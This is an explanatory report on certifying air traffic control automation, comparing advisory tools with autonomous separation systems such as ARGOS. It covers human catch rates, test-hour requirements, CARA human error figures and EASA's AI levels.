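# Decision support and autonomous control: certifying AI with and without a human to catch its errors

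## What decision support, control authority and certification mean

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart by watching their positions on a display and giving instructions to pilots. Computers have helped with this work for decades. They first warned of danger, then predicted it further ahead, and in trials now suggest how to respond. Regulators usually require less of a system that informs or advises a controller than of one that issues instructions itself, reasoning that the controller can catch its mistakes. Similar reasoning shapes the approval of AI in medicine and road vehicles. Whether the reasoning is sound depends on which tasks the person and the machine each do, and on exactly what the regulator approves.

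### One pair of aircraft, four systems

Suppose two airliners are flying at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles. Each flies at 480 knots, and both will reach the crossing point at the same moment. The distance between them is shrinking by a little over 11 nautical miles a minute. The rules require them to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers call this situation a conflict, meaning a predicted loss of the required minimum distance.

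The oldest of the four systems is the conflict alert, known in Europe as short-term conflict alert. It uses surveillance data to project the aircraft's tracks forward and warns the controller when two aircraft are, or soon will be, too close. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the intergovernmental body that supports European air traffic management, give a warning time of up to two minutes. For this pair, a two-minute warning would come when the aircraft are about 28 nautical miles apart. The alert identifies the two aircraft but normally doesn't suggest a solution. In the time available, the controller has to notice the alert, work out a solution, speak the instruction and hear the pilot read it back, and the crew has to turn or climb.

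A planning aid, or conflict probe, works earlier. Ten minutes before the pair would lose separation, they are still nearly 120 nautical miles apart, and a small change of heading is enough to keep them apart. Some planning tools look much further ahead, such as SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using on a limited basis around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams to find congestion hours or days in advance, and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. FLYING noted that human controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

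Other tools also propose a solution, such as a ten-degree right turn for one of the two aircraft. Project Bluebird, run by the British air traffic provider NATS with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is investigating AI for this kind of work. A researcher on the project, writing in Stuff, described agents that would recommend instructions for the controller to assess. Unmanned Airspace reported that eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, tried such a tool at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. They separated simulated traffic both with conflict detection alone and with added AI proposals based on real controllers' decisions.

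The fourth system sends the turn itself. EUROCONTROL's control centre at Maastricht has been developing such a system, called ARGOS. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, it would propose the best solutions to the controller and, in certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out alone. Hendrickx writes in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* that the computer would keep aircraft apart by itself in basic situations and support the controller in complex ones. It would send instructions by data link, then use data transmitted by the aircraft to check that the crew had entered them.

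EUROCONTROL classes the conflict alert as a safety net, not as decision support. The alert's only purpose is to add safety, and EUROCONTROL tells providers to ignore it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. A decision-support tool, in EUROCONTROL's narrower sense, may change how the controller works and let the controller handle more aircraft. If the alert fails, the controller still has, in principle, a manageable amount of traffic, whereas the loss of a planning aid may leave the controller with more traffic than anyone would have accepted without it.

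### Who decides and who acts

Under the broader and more common definition, a decision-support tool is any system that gives information, alerts or advice while a person decides and acts. The alert, the probe and the proposing tool all fit this definition. ARGOS on a quiet night would be an autonomous controller, which is a system with authority to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

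Engineers also describe the person's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the person acts or approves. A human on the loop supervises while the system acts by itself, and can step in. A human out of the loop has no practical chance to change the action and may never learn of it.

*Flight to the Future* (1997), the first of two reports by a US National Research Council panel on air traffic control, sets out a finer scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The loop terms in the right-hand column below are not part of his scale.

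| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | In the loop |
| 2 to 4 | Offers every option, then a short list, then a single suggestion | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop only if there is time to reverse the action |
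| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or at its own discretion | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Out of the loop |

The important step for approval is between levels 5 and 6. If the controller is distracted, the computer's instruction goes out only at level 6 and above.

"Authority" also has a stricter meaning. The 1997 report, following the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, reserves the word for functions that the operator cannot override. Its example is the Airbus A320, whose flight computers keep the aircraft within limits that pilots can exceed only by switching some of the computers off. An air traffic system that sends a turn instruction without asking the controller, but lets the controller cancel it, has authority only in the weaker sense.

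Maastricht chose to start with full automation in a narrow set of simple situations and widen from there, rather than climb this scale one step at a time. Hendrickx contrasts this with a gradual transfer of functions in all kinds of traffic, which he says inevitably leads through a stage where the computer makes most decisions and operators monitor it. Maastricht's route avoids that stage, so the people building the system plan to skip having a human on the loop and do not count on one as a safeguard.

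### The 1998 recommendation

The conflict alert exposes a weakness in Sheridan's scale. The alert offers no options, so it belongs at level 1, the same level as a bare radar screen. The panel addressed this in its second report, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by dividing automation into three kinds. Information automation covers gathering, filtering, combining and predicting. Decision automation covers how far the computer narrows the choice of action, and the ten levels still apply to it. Action automation covers carrying out the choice, and the panel gave it two values, manual or automatic. A conflict probe scores high on information and low on response, a combination the panel thought appropriate.

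The panel recommended high levels of information automation. It would also let the computer do most of the deciding in tasks with little uncertainty and risk, such as handing an aircraft over to the next controller. In tasks with more uncertainty and risk, it said automation should only suggest one preferred option, which the controller should then carry out by hand or by voice. The panel reasoned that physically giving the instruction would encourage the controller to review it first.

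The panel considered automatically transmitted instructions riskier than its limit allowed, because the pilot might be unable to comply or might follow them wrongly. ARGOS would therefore exceed that limit, even in light traffic, though its check on what the crew has entered partly addresses the concern. The panel would allow a design to exceed the limit if it prevented loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and if people could recover when it failed. It gave no figure for how well controllers would have to maintain these abilities or recover from a failure.

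### Missed, false and nuisance alerts

A missed alert is a real conflict for which the system gives no warning or warns too late. A false alert warns of a conflict that doesn't exist. EUROCONTROL's examples are alerts caused by radar reflections and by split tracks, in which one aircraft shows up as two. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rules but needs no action. For example, if the crew of a climbing aircraft has already agreed to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft, an alert that doesn't account for the agreement is a nuisance.

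Designers have to balance earlier warnings against unnecessary alerts. A system that predicts conflicts further ahead gives more time to respond, but it also flags more aircraft that would have turned or levelled off anyway. EUROCONTROL says that because this balance is necessary, nobody should expect the system to give adequate warning of every conflict that matters. If an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, the system may give no useful warning at all.

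Since a missed conflict may end in a collision, designers set the threshold to avoid misses. Because real conflicts are rare, most alarms can then be false. The National Research Council gives the example of a very good alarm that detects 99.9% of hazards and goes off wrongly in 5.9% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, then in a million situations the alarm catches 999 of the 1,000 hazards and also goes off in about 59,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Roughly one alarm in 60 is real (the panel's own figure is one in 59).

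This makes casual statements about accuracy hard to interpret. A controller told the Bluebird researcher that conflict alert predictions are right "98% of the time, or whatever they are". The alarm in the panel's example is right in 94% of all situations, but when it goes off, it is wrong more than 98% of the time. A controller deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know how often alarms are wrong.

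The same software error also does different damage depending on who acts. If the software predicts a conflict that does not exist, a human controller who receives the alert loses a few seconds and perhaps a little trust in the software, while an autonomous system would turn an aircraft unnecessarily, possibly towards a third one. If the software misses a real conflict, a human controller who is still watching the traffic is no worse off than without the alert, but under autonomous control there may be nobody watching.

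### How a safety approval works

To approve a system, assessors first list the hazards to aircraft, and only then examine the system itself. For the conflict alert, one hazard is that two aircraft converge and no warning appears. For a system that sends instructions, another is that it turns an aircraft into the path of other traffic. Assessors then grade each hazard by severity, meaning the worst outcome they can reasonably expect from it, from slightly more work for the controller to a collision.

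The more severe a hazard is, the less often it can be allowed to occur. One that only adds work may be acceptable fairly often, but one that leads straight to a collision must occur no more than about once in a hundred million flight hours.

Rates of this kind suit parts that wear out, because engineers can count the failures. Software fails when it meets a combination of inputs that its designers handled wrongly. The National Research Council explained that testing alone cannot show how often this will happen, because there are too many possible input sequences to try, and a program that works for two neighbouring inputs may still fail for one between them. Assessors therefore also assign an assurance level, which sets how much evidence of correct development the software needs. At a demanding level, the developer may have to trace every requirement through to code and tests, with independent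 reviewers checking the work. A low level requires far less evidence, and much of the cost of approval depends on the level assigned.

The last step is to collect the evidence (tests, analyses, simulations with controllers, records from service) and set it out in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. EUROCONTROL's material for conflict alert includes a model safety argument, an outline safety case and a hazard assessment for changes at the Semmerzake control centre in Belgium. The material contains few fixed numbers. Providers must keep false and nuisance alerts to "an effective minimum", which depends on local circumstances.

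Three parties share the work. The equipment maker shows that the product meets its specification and supplies the development evidence. The air navigation service provider, which employs the controllers, shows that the product is safe in its own airspace, with its own procedures and staff. An aviation authority sets the rules, reviews the evidence and grants or refuses approval. In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it, with a separate office responsible for oversight.

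In everyday speech, "certification" can mean the authority's certificate for a type of equipment, its certificate for the provider, or its acceptance of one change at one centre. These are separate decisions, and the human check does not play the same part in all of them. A maker can show that an alert is visible and timely, but only the provider can gather evidence on how a particular centre's controllers will respond at four in the morning after a run of nuisance alerts. Any credit for a human check therefore depends partly on facts outside the product.

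Giving an AI system more authority does not automatically bring a new approval process. Hendrickx lists the existing certification process as the one to follow for ARGOS. However, he expects legal liability to shift from operators towards organisations and producers, and from negligence towards product defects.

### The claim about the human check

The 1997 report argues that a system needs a person mainly because no designer can foresee every situation, so somebody must monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Treating decision support more leniently also assumes that this person catches errors often enough, which requires evidence.

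A safety target limits how often a harm, such as a collision, may happen. If every dangerous error by the system leads to that harm, the tolerable error rate can be no higher than the target. If a person notices and corrects some of the errors in time, only the rest can cause harm, so the system may err more often and still meet the target. The share of errors that the person corrects is the catch rate. Because the system's errors no longer lead directly to the harm, assessors may also give the system a lower assurance level, and its maker then needs less evidence to win approval.

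Both claims depend on the catch rate being the rate at which working controllers, under their ordinary load and in the seconds available, catch the errors this particular tool makes. There is reason to doubt the last condition even with a simple alert, because EUROCONTROL warns that a controller may fail to notice an alert, or to recognise why it was issued, for the same reasons that he or she overlooked the conflict.

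## How a human check changes the tolerable error rate

Take a tool at one control position that makes dangerous errors at a steady average rate, and a controller who catches a fixed share of them. Harm then occurs at the tool's error rate multiplied by the probability that the controller fails to catch an error. Rearranged, this gives the highest error rate that still meets the target:

*tolerable error rate = target rate of harm ÷ probability that the person fails to catch an error*

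In an invented example, the target is at most one harmful event in 10 million hours of operation. With nobody to catch errors, the tool can err no more than once in 10 million hours. If the controller misses 1 error in 100, the tool can err a hundred times as often, or once in 100,000 hours. If the controller misses 30 in 100, the tool can err only about once in 3 million hours.

The same ratio determines how much less evidence is needed. If a tool fails at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than *r*, a tester has to run the tool without a failure for long enough that a tool with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That happens when *rt* is about 3, so the test must last about 3/*r* hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

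| Errors the person misses | Tolerable error rate of the tool | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All (no human check) | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 30 in 100 | 1 in about 3 million hours | 9 million |
| 10 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

A hundred control positions running the tool day and night would collect 300,000 hours in about four months. They would need ten years to collect 9 million hours and 34 years to collect 30 million. A single failure during the test raises the number of hours required by more than half.

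Most of the increase in the tolerable error rate comes from the last few percentage points of the controller's catch rate. A controller who catches 70% of the errors raises the tolerable rate only about threefold. Slightly overestimating a high catch rate can therefore greatly increase harm. If an assessor assumes the controller catches 99% of the errors and the true figure is 97%, harm occurs at three times the target rate.

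The formula treats every uncaught error as harmful. Many would do no damage, because the aircraft would happen to miss each other or another safeguard would work. If one uncaught error in 20 caused a collision, every tolerable rate in the table would rise twentyfold, and the ratios between the rows would stay the same. The formula also leaves out harm the person causes, for example by rejecting a sound proposal and choosing a worse one.

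Real targets can be stricter than one in 10 million. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) examined two known problems with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots and tells them to climb or descend. It estimated the resulting risk at 7.6 collisions per billion flight hours, more than seven times the tolerable rate for catastrophes caused by equipment. The limit on collisions was not loosened even though TCAS only advises pilots.

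### What a controller needs in order to catch an error

In the example of the two airliners on crossing tracks, a tool might propose a ten-degree right turn that would take one of them towards a third aircraft. The controller can object only if something other than the proposal shows the third aircraft. A separate display helps little if it uses the same surveillance data and the third aircraft has dropped out of that data.

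The controller's ability to check a proposal also depends on the time available. With ten minutes' warning, the controller can follow the proposed track across the sector and look for other traffic, but two minutes leaves little time for that. Hemm, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of System Safety Risks for NextGen Concepts and Technologies*, modelled one design in which a controller monitors the automation and another in which the controller takes an active part. Their first-order results suggested that the time available for detecting and resolving conflicts at short range is critical.

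The controller must also be able to judge the proposal, which takes much the same skill as solving the conflict unaided. A controller who rarely solves conflicts may lose some of that skill. Some errors are also far easier to see than others: an instruction to descend below the ground is obviously wrong, but a turn that leaves 4 nautical miles between aircraft instead of 5 looks much like a good one.

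The check can fail at any step. If the controller has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, which are noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, finding a remedy and delivering it in time, the overall catch rate is about 81%. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed 99.75% of the time.

### Failing on the same cases

The formula uses the probability that the person fails *when the tool has already failed*. A controller can fail much more often in those cases than on average over all traffic, because the situations that cause the tool to fail may also be hard for people.

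Suppose a tool handles 10 million situations, of which 1% are hard. It errs once in 100,000 easy situations and once in 1,000 hard ones, so it makes about 99 errors in easy situations and 100 in hard ones. The controller would misjudge 1 easy situation in 100 and half of the hard ones, and so misses about 1 of the easy errors and 50 of the hard ones, or roughly a quarter of the total. The tool can therefore err about four times as often as it could without a controller. Using the controller's average failure rate over all situations, about 1.5%, would put this figure at 67 times, which is too high because about half of the tool's errors occur in hard situations.

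Engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable software from several less reliable programs. Separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, and the system took a majority vote. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the programs still fail together even when the teams work independently. An input that makes one program fail is probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. In the best-known test, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that the versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

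Those experiments compared programs with programs, so their figures don't carry over to a controller and a tool. A person and a computer work so differently that in some cases their errors could be negatively correlated. For example, the software may accept a false track from a radar reflection that an experienced controller would easily recognize. In such cases the controller would catch more of the tool's errors than the average catch rate would suggest. But shared data and the tool's influence on the controller both make the two more likely to fail together. A person who sees a proposal presented with high confidence may check less than one who starts from a blank screen. This tendency, known as automation bias, makes the person's failure partly a consequence of the tool's. Its size has to be measured by experiment, and a later section covers the measured catch rates.

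### Putting a number on the controller

European safety cases compare risk with numerical targets, so analysts need some figure for the controller. Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, describe a method for producing one, Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). The analyst picks the generic task that best matches the job in question and takes its standard error probability. For each adverse condition, such as time pressure, the analyst then multiplies by a factor:

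*factor = (maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1*

The method supplies the maximum effect. The assessed proportion, between 0.05 and 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. These are some of the standard probabilities:

| Controller's task | Probability of error | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique, trusted alarm with both sound and light | 0.0004 | None given |
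| Identify a routine conflict | 0.01 | None given ("holding value") |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Identify an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

CARA has no generic task for recognising that a computer's recommendation is wrong, which is the task that matters most here. One analyst might argue that it resembles identifying a routine conflict, and use a miss rate of 0.01. Another might argue that it is closer to the unanticipated change, because the controller isn't expecting an error and has no alarm to announce it, and use 0.3. These are also the two miss rates in the invented example, where they led to 300,000 and 9 million test hours respectively. For a tool that is usually right, the second analyst seems to have the better case, but CARA doesn't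 settle which rate to use.

Adverse conditions widen the range further. Low vigilance can multiply the error probability by up to 3, and traffic complexity by up to 10. If the probability for a routine conflict starts at 0.01, an analyst who thinks both conditions barely apply gets about 0.016, and one who thinks both apply fully gets 0.3. "Trust in system" may be the most important condition on the list for an AI adviser, but it has no assigned multiplier.

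Gibson and Kirwan acknowledge much of this. A "holding value" is a placeholder until better data arrive, and EUROCONTROL was still reviewing CARA when they wrote. They tried CARA on three safety cases, making 27 assessments, and in one case compared the results with those of HEART, the older general method on which CARA is modelled. The results generally agreed to within a factor of ten. They call this a positive sign of convergence but say it does not test the reliability of either method. A factor of ten may be good enough for a rough ranking of hazards, but in the formula above it is the difference between 300,000 and 3 million hours of testing.

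CARA's developers prefer to combine data using the geometric mean, which suits numbers that spread over several powers of ten. But it gives less weight to the worst cases, so it can understate how many errors controllers miss. If controllers miss 1 error in 100 in one setting and 50 in 100 in another, the geometric mean is about 7 in 100. If the two settings produce equally many errors, the controllers miss about 25 in 100 overall, and the harm depends on this higher rate.

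Still, CARA rests on more than opinion, since several of its figures come from published studies or simulations. Kirwan, Gibson and Hickling (2008) describe gathering controller error data as a first step towards a human reliability method for air traffic management. CARA also covers mistakes that the person adds, and puts the probability of a verbal slip in issuing an instruction at 0.002, or 1 in 500. A readback will expose some of those slips, but a system that transmits its own instructions doesn't make them.

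### When the machine checks the person

A conflict alert reverses the roles, because it is there to catch what the controller overlooks. An alert that sometimes misses conflicts does harm only if the controller relies on it and so scans the traffic less carefully.

Let *h* be the share of conflicts that the controller overlooks without an alert, and *k* the share overlooked once the controller is used to having one. Let *q* be the share of those overlooked conflicts that stay unresolved despite the alert. The alert changes the share of unresolved conflicts from *h* to *k* × *q*, so it improves safety as long as *k*/*h* is less than 1/*q*. If one overlooked conflict in ten stays unresolved despite the alert, the controller can overlook up to ten times as many conflicts as before without the alert doing net harm.

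That is a generous margin, but *q* also includes alerts to which the controller doesn't respond adequately. Suppose the alert is absent or late in 5% of overlooked conflicts, and the controller fails to act on 1% of the remaining alerts. Then *q* is about 6%, and the alert breaks even when the scan is 17 times worse. If a long run of unnecessary alerts leads the controller to disregard 30% of them, *q* rises to about 34% even though the software's own miss rate hasn't changed, and the alert does net harm once the scan is three times worse.

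Traffic growth can also use up the margin. The number of possible pairs of aircraft grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft, so 20% more traffic in a sector means about 44% more pairs that could come into conflict. If a provider raised traffic because it trusted the alert, the alert would have to make up for those extra conflicts. EUROCONTROL prevents this by requiring providers to ignore the alert when setting capacity.

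Littlewood and Strigini's account of reliability requirements helps to explain why an alert needs less proof. They consider a rate of failures per hour appropriate for a system that actively controls a dangerous process, and suggest the probability of failure on demand for a protective system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. An alert that fails on one demand in ten still catches nine out of ten conflicts that the controller missed, and about 30 successes in a row are enough to show that level with 95% confidence. But the demands have to resemble conflicts that controllers really overlook. Thirty textbook encounters would provide little evidence about an alert that tends to fail on the same confusing tracks as the controller.

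Rare conflicts make it hard to keep the controller's response rate high. The National Research Council's alarm was right about once in 60 soundings, based on one situation in 1,000 being hazardous. If controllers solve most conflicts early and only one situation in 10,000 is still hazardous, the same alarm is right about once in 590 soundings, so better work by controllers makes it seem less reliable. Better detection would hardly change this, because the alarm already detects 99.9% of hazards. Cutting wrong alarms tenfold would bring the figure back to about one in 60.

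The base rate is even lower for outright collisions. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put mid-air collisions involving jet transports at one in 100 million flight hours. An alarm that never missed a collision and gave only one false warning per 10,000 flight hours would still give 10,000 false warnings for every collision. This is a limiting case, because actual alerts respond to loss of separation, which is more common. The rates that providers have measured in service appear later.

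A more sensitive alert can therefore be less safe. In an invented example, one setting misses 1% of the conflicts that controllers overlook, but it produces so many unnecessary alerts that controllers disregard 30% of its alerts. A less sensitive setting misses 10%, but controllers disregard only 5% of its alerts. The first setting leaves about 31% of overlooked conflicts uncaught, and the second about 15%. An assessor who looked only at the software's missed alerts would choose the worse setting.

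### Automated separation without credit for a controller

Researchers have also estimated the safety of a system that would separate aircraft by itself. The Advanced Airspace Concept, a NASA proposal, has two ground-based layers. The Autoresolver looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and sends new trajectories to the aircraft. A simpler backup called TSAFE handles any conflicts still unresolved in the last three minutes. The next safeguards are TCAS and, as a last resort, pilots looking out of the window. Controllers would handle emergencies and special requests.

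In 2006, John Andrews, Heinz Erzberger and Jerry Welch published a safety analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept using a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of an accident. Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* summarises their finding that, with suitably designed safety features, the concept could reach the safety levels expected in 20 to 30 years. Donohue's *Safety Rapporteur Report*, a 2005 seminar summary, includes slides of Andrews's model. In one example, TSAFE fails 1 time in 100, and TCAS fails 1 time in 10 when TSAFE has already failed. The TCAS figure is rightly conditional on TSAFE's failure, because the two layers may fail together.

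Thipphavong's own study simulated the components of each layer, including those that several layers share. It estimated an average of 87 years between near mid-air collisions and 246 years between collisions. The result depended mostly on the transponder, the radio unit that answers radar and broadcasts an aircraft's position. The ground system locates aircraft mainly through their transponders, TSAFE sends its instructions through them, and TCAS depends on them too. Cases in which the ground system could not locate at least one aircraft made up about 93% of the estimated near-collision risk. When Thipphavong multiplied the transponder's failure probability by 100, the average time between near collisions fell from 87 years to 3. *Safety and sensitivity analysis of the advanced airspace concept for nextgen* (Shortle, Sherry and colleagues, 2012) also identified transponder failure as a critical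 parameter.

The human check in the simulation is the pilot. Thipphavong gives pilots a 30% chance of failing to see and avoid the other aircraft once everything else has failed. Raising that chance to 50% shortened the time between near collisions to 46 years. Raising the probability that the two ground layers fail to detect a conflict by 20% had about the same effect, shortening the time to 45 years.

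The analysis assumes that the controller prevents none of these near-collisions, which may be too pessimistic. Thipphavong notes that radar still picks up a reflection from an aircraft whose transponder has failed, and that a controller could use it, but the simulation leaves this out. As a rough illustration, if the controller missed 30% of these cases, which is CARA's figure for an unanticipated change on the display, the near-collision estimate would fall by about two thirds. The reduction depends on the controller having information that the automation doesn't use, so a controller who watched only the transponder data would help very little. Two thirds is probably optimistic, because the controller would still lack the altitude that the transponder normally reports.

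Thipphavong's other assumptions also favor the automation: any resolution that reaches the crew works, and the crew carries it out correctly. Thipphavong also gives TSAFE's resolution software a failure probability of one in a million and marks the figure "assumed". Volovoi (2011) developed a faster and more precise calculation for the same system, and argued that its main benefit was to make the contributing risks easier to see when the inputs are so uncertain. A more precise calculation can't replace missing evidence about the software.

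### What testing can show

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, asked how long it would take to gather that evidence by testing. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for 10 billion hours between failures on average, so ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

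Fixing faults as they are found doesn't make the method practical, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and calculated that its makers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the error rate if programs fail independently, but testing can't establish that they do. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion. Now suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely produce no joint failure,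 and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run without failing for some period, say a thousand hours, should give even odds that it will run for at least that long again before its first failure. To justify a much stronger claim, the observer needs strong evidence from other sources, and a developer's record is seldom enough. In their simplest model, a developer who succeeded in all ten earlier projects still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short on the next one.

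These results are the best argument for relying on a human check. Butler and Finelli call failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million per hour "moderate reliability", and the easier half of that range can be tested. In the invented example, a controller who really catches 99 errors in 100 reduces the testing required from 30 million hours to 300,000, which makes it feasible. With a target of one in a billion per hour, the same controller reduces it from 3 billion hours to 30 million, which is still impractical for most projects.

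However, somebody then has to show that the controller catches 99 in 100 errors. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 errors in a row with no misses. If the tool errs once in 100,000 hours, ordinary service would take 30 million hours to supply 300 errors, as long as testing the tool with no human check. The human check shortens testing overall only if researchers can plant errors in simulations and measure how many the controllers catch. At one planted error per two-hour session, 300 errors take 600 hours, which is practical. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones the tool will make, and the controllers must not be expecting them, which is hard to arrange when real errors would be years apart.

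One response to the pessimism about testing is to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Butler himself concluded, on a NASA page about formal methods, that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use such proofs, the most rigorous methods available. Littlewood and Strigini saw value in proofs but pointed out that people and proof software make mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

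Some argue that if nobody can demonstrate an error rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to require good development practice instead, which is the logic behind assurance levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call graded good practice reasonable in principle, but object that it doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system and that there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. Their objection also applies when assessors lower an assurance level because of a human check. The assessors can say how much development evidence they have waived, but not how many more errors the software will make as a result.

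Computing power has somewhat weakened the original argument. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in the same article that fast, cheap computers make very long simulated tests feasible. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although others often attribute one to them. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The main doubts about very long simulated tests are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kuchar, 2005) describes an established form of this approach, which combines millions of simulated encounters with an analysis of failures. Because a simulator can run the tool thousands of times faster than real time but can't speed up a human controller,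 computing power helps much more with measuring the tool's error rate than with measuring the catch rate.

The calculation also needs to account for uncertainty about the catch rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that reliability claims are rarely certain and that assessors should treat their confidence in them formally. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that controllers miss no more than 1 error in 100, but can say nothing about the miss rate if that is wrong. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that controllers miss every error. The average miss rate is then about 6 in 100, so the tool may err about 17 times as often as it could without a human check, rather than 100 times. To allow even 50 times as many errors, the assessor would have to be about 99% sure of the 1-in-100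 limit.

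## How aviation rules separate assistance from autonomy

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems on two scales. The AI level describes how a system and its user divide decisions and actions between them. The assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could do, and it determines how much evidence of correct development the maker must supply. Under EASA's guidance, a system that only advises can still need a high assurance level, because a human check lowers that level only if the safety assessment credits the person with catching errors.

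### Who decides, who acts and who can override

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules that programmers wrote. A concept paper tells companies what evidence EASA expects to ask for, but it isn't law. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't fully cover.

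In Issue 02, EASA built its levels on a paper from 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For each level, EASA states which of these functions the system supports or performs, and how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The air traffic illustrations in the table are not EASA's.

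| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Air traffic illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Shows where two aircraft will be in ten minutes |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Proposes a turn, which the controller gives by voice |
| 2A | Acts under the user's direction | Full | Transmits the turn once the controller accepts it |
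| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under the user's supervision | Partial | Resolves some conflicts while the controller follows each one and can step in |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it after an alert | Limited | Separates a sector's traffic and calls a controller when it finds no solution |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | Not applicable | Separates traffic with no controller |

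In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with the user or link to a decision.

A display that predicts an aircraft's path is at Level 1A. It moves to 1B when it helps the controller choose what to do, even if the controller can only accept or amend a single proposal. At Level 2B, unlike 2A, the system takes over some decisions, shares an understanding of the situation with the user and can change how they divide the work as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot.

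The line between Levels 1 and 2 is harder to apply. Suppose a controller clicks to accept a proposed turn and the computer transmits it. According to EASA's overview, users carry out all actions themselves at Level 1, and a system that automatically executes a user's decision is at Level 2A. But a note elsewhere in Issue 02 allows some automatic action at Level 1, depending on how the system will operate. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which here means 2A.

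Level 2A also includes systems that act unless somebody stops them, such as EASA's example of an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot decides to go around. Sheridan's scale separates a computer that waits for approval (level 5) from one that acts unless vetoed (level 6), but EASA can place both at Level 2A, where the user has "full" authority.

EASA separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether the user can intervene in every decision or action. At Level 3A, the user can override the system only where safety requires it, typically after an alert. In EASA's example, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when alerted. All of these tests concern what the user is able to do, so a tool's AI level would stay the same if controllers caught 30% of its errors instead of 99%.

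The AI level is also fixed, because an applicant has to classify the system by the highest capability it offers, even if the system uses that capability only part of the time. ARGOS, the Maastricht system, would act alone only in certain conditions, such as night traffic. If EASA applied the scheme to ARGOS, the level for acting alone would apply at all times. The scheme covers only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventional conflict alert has an assurance level but no AI level.

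### A separate scale for harm

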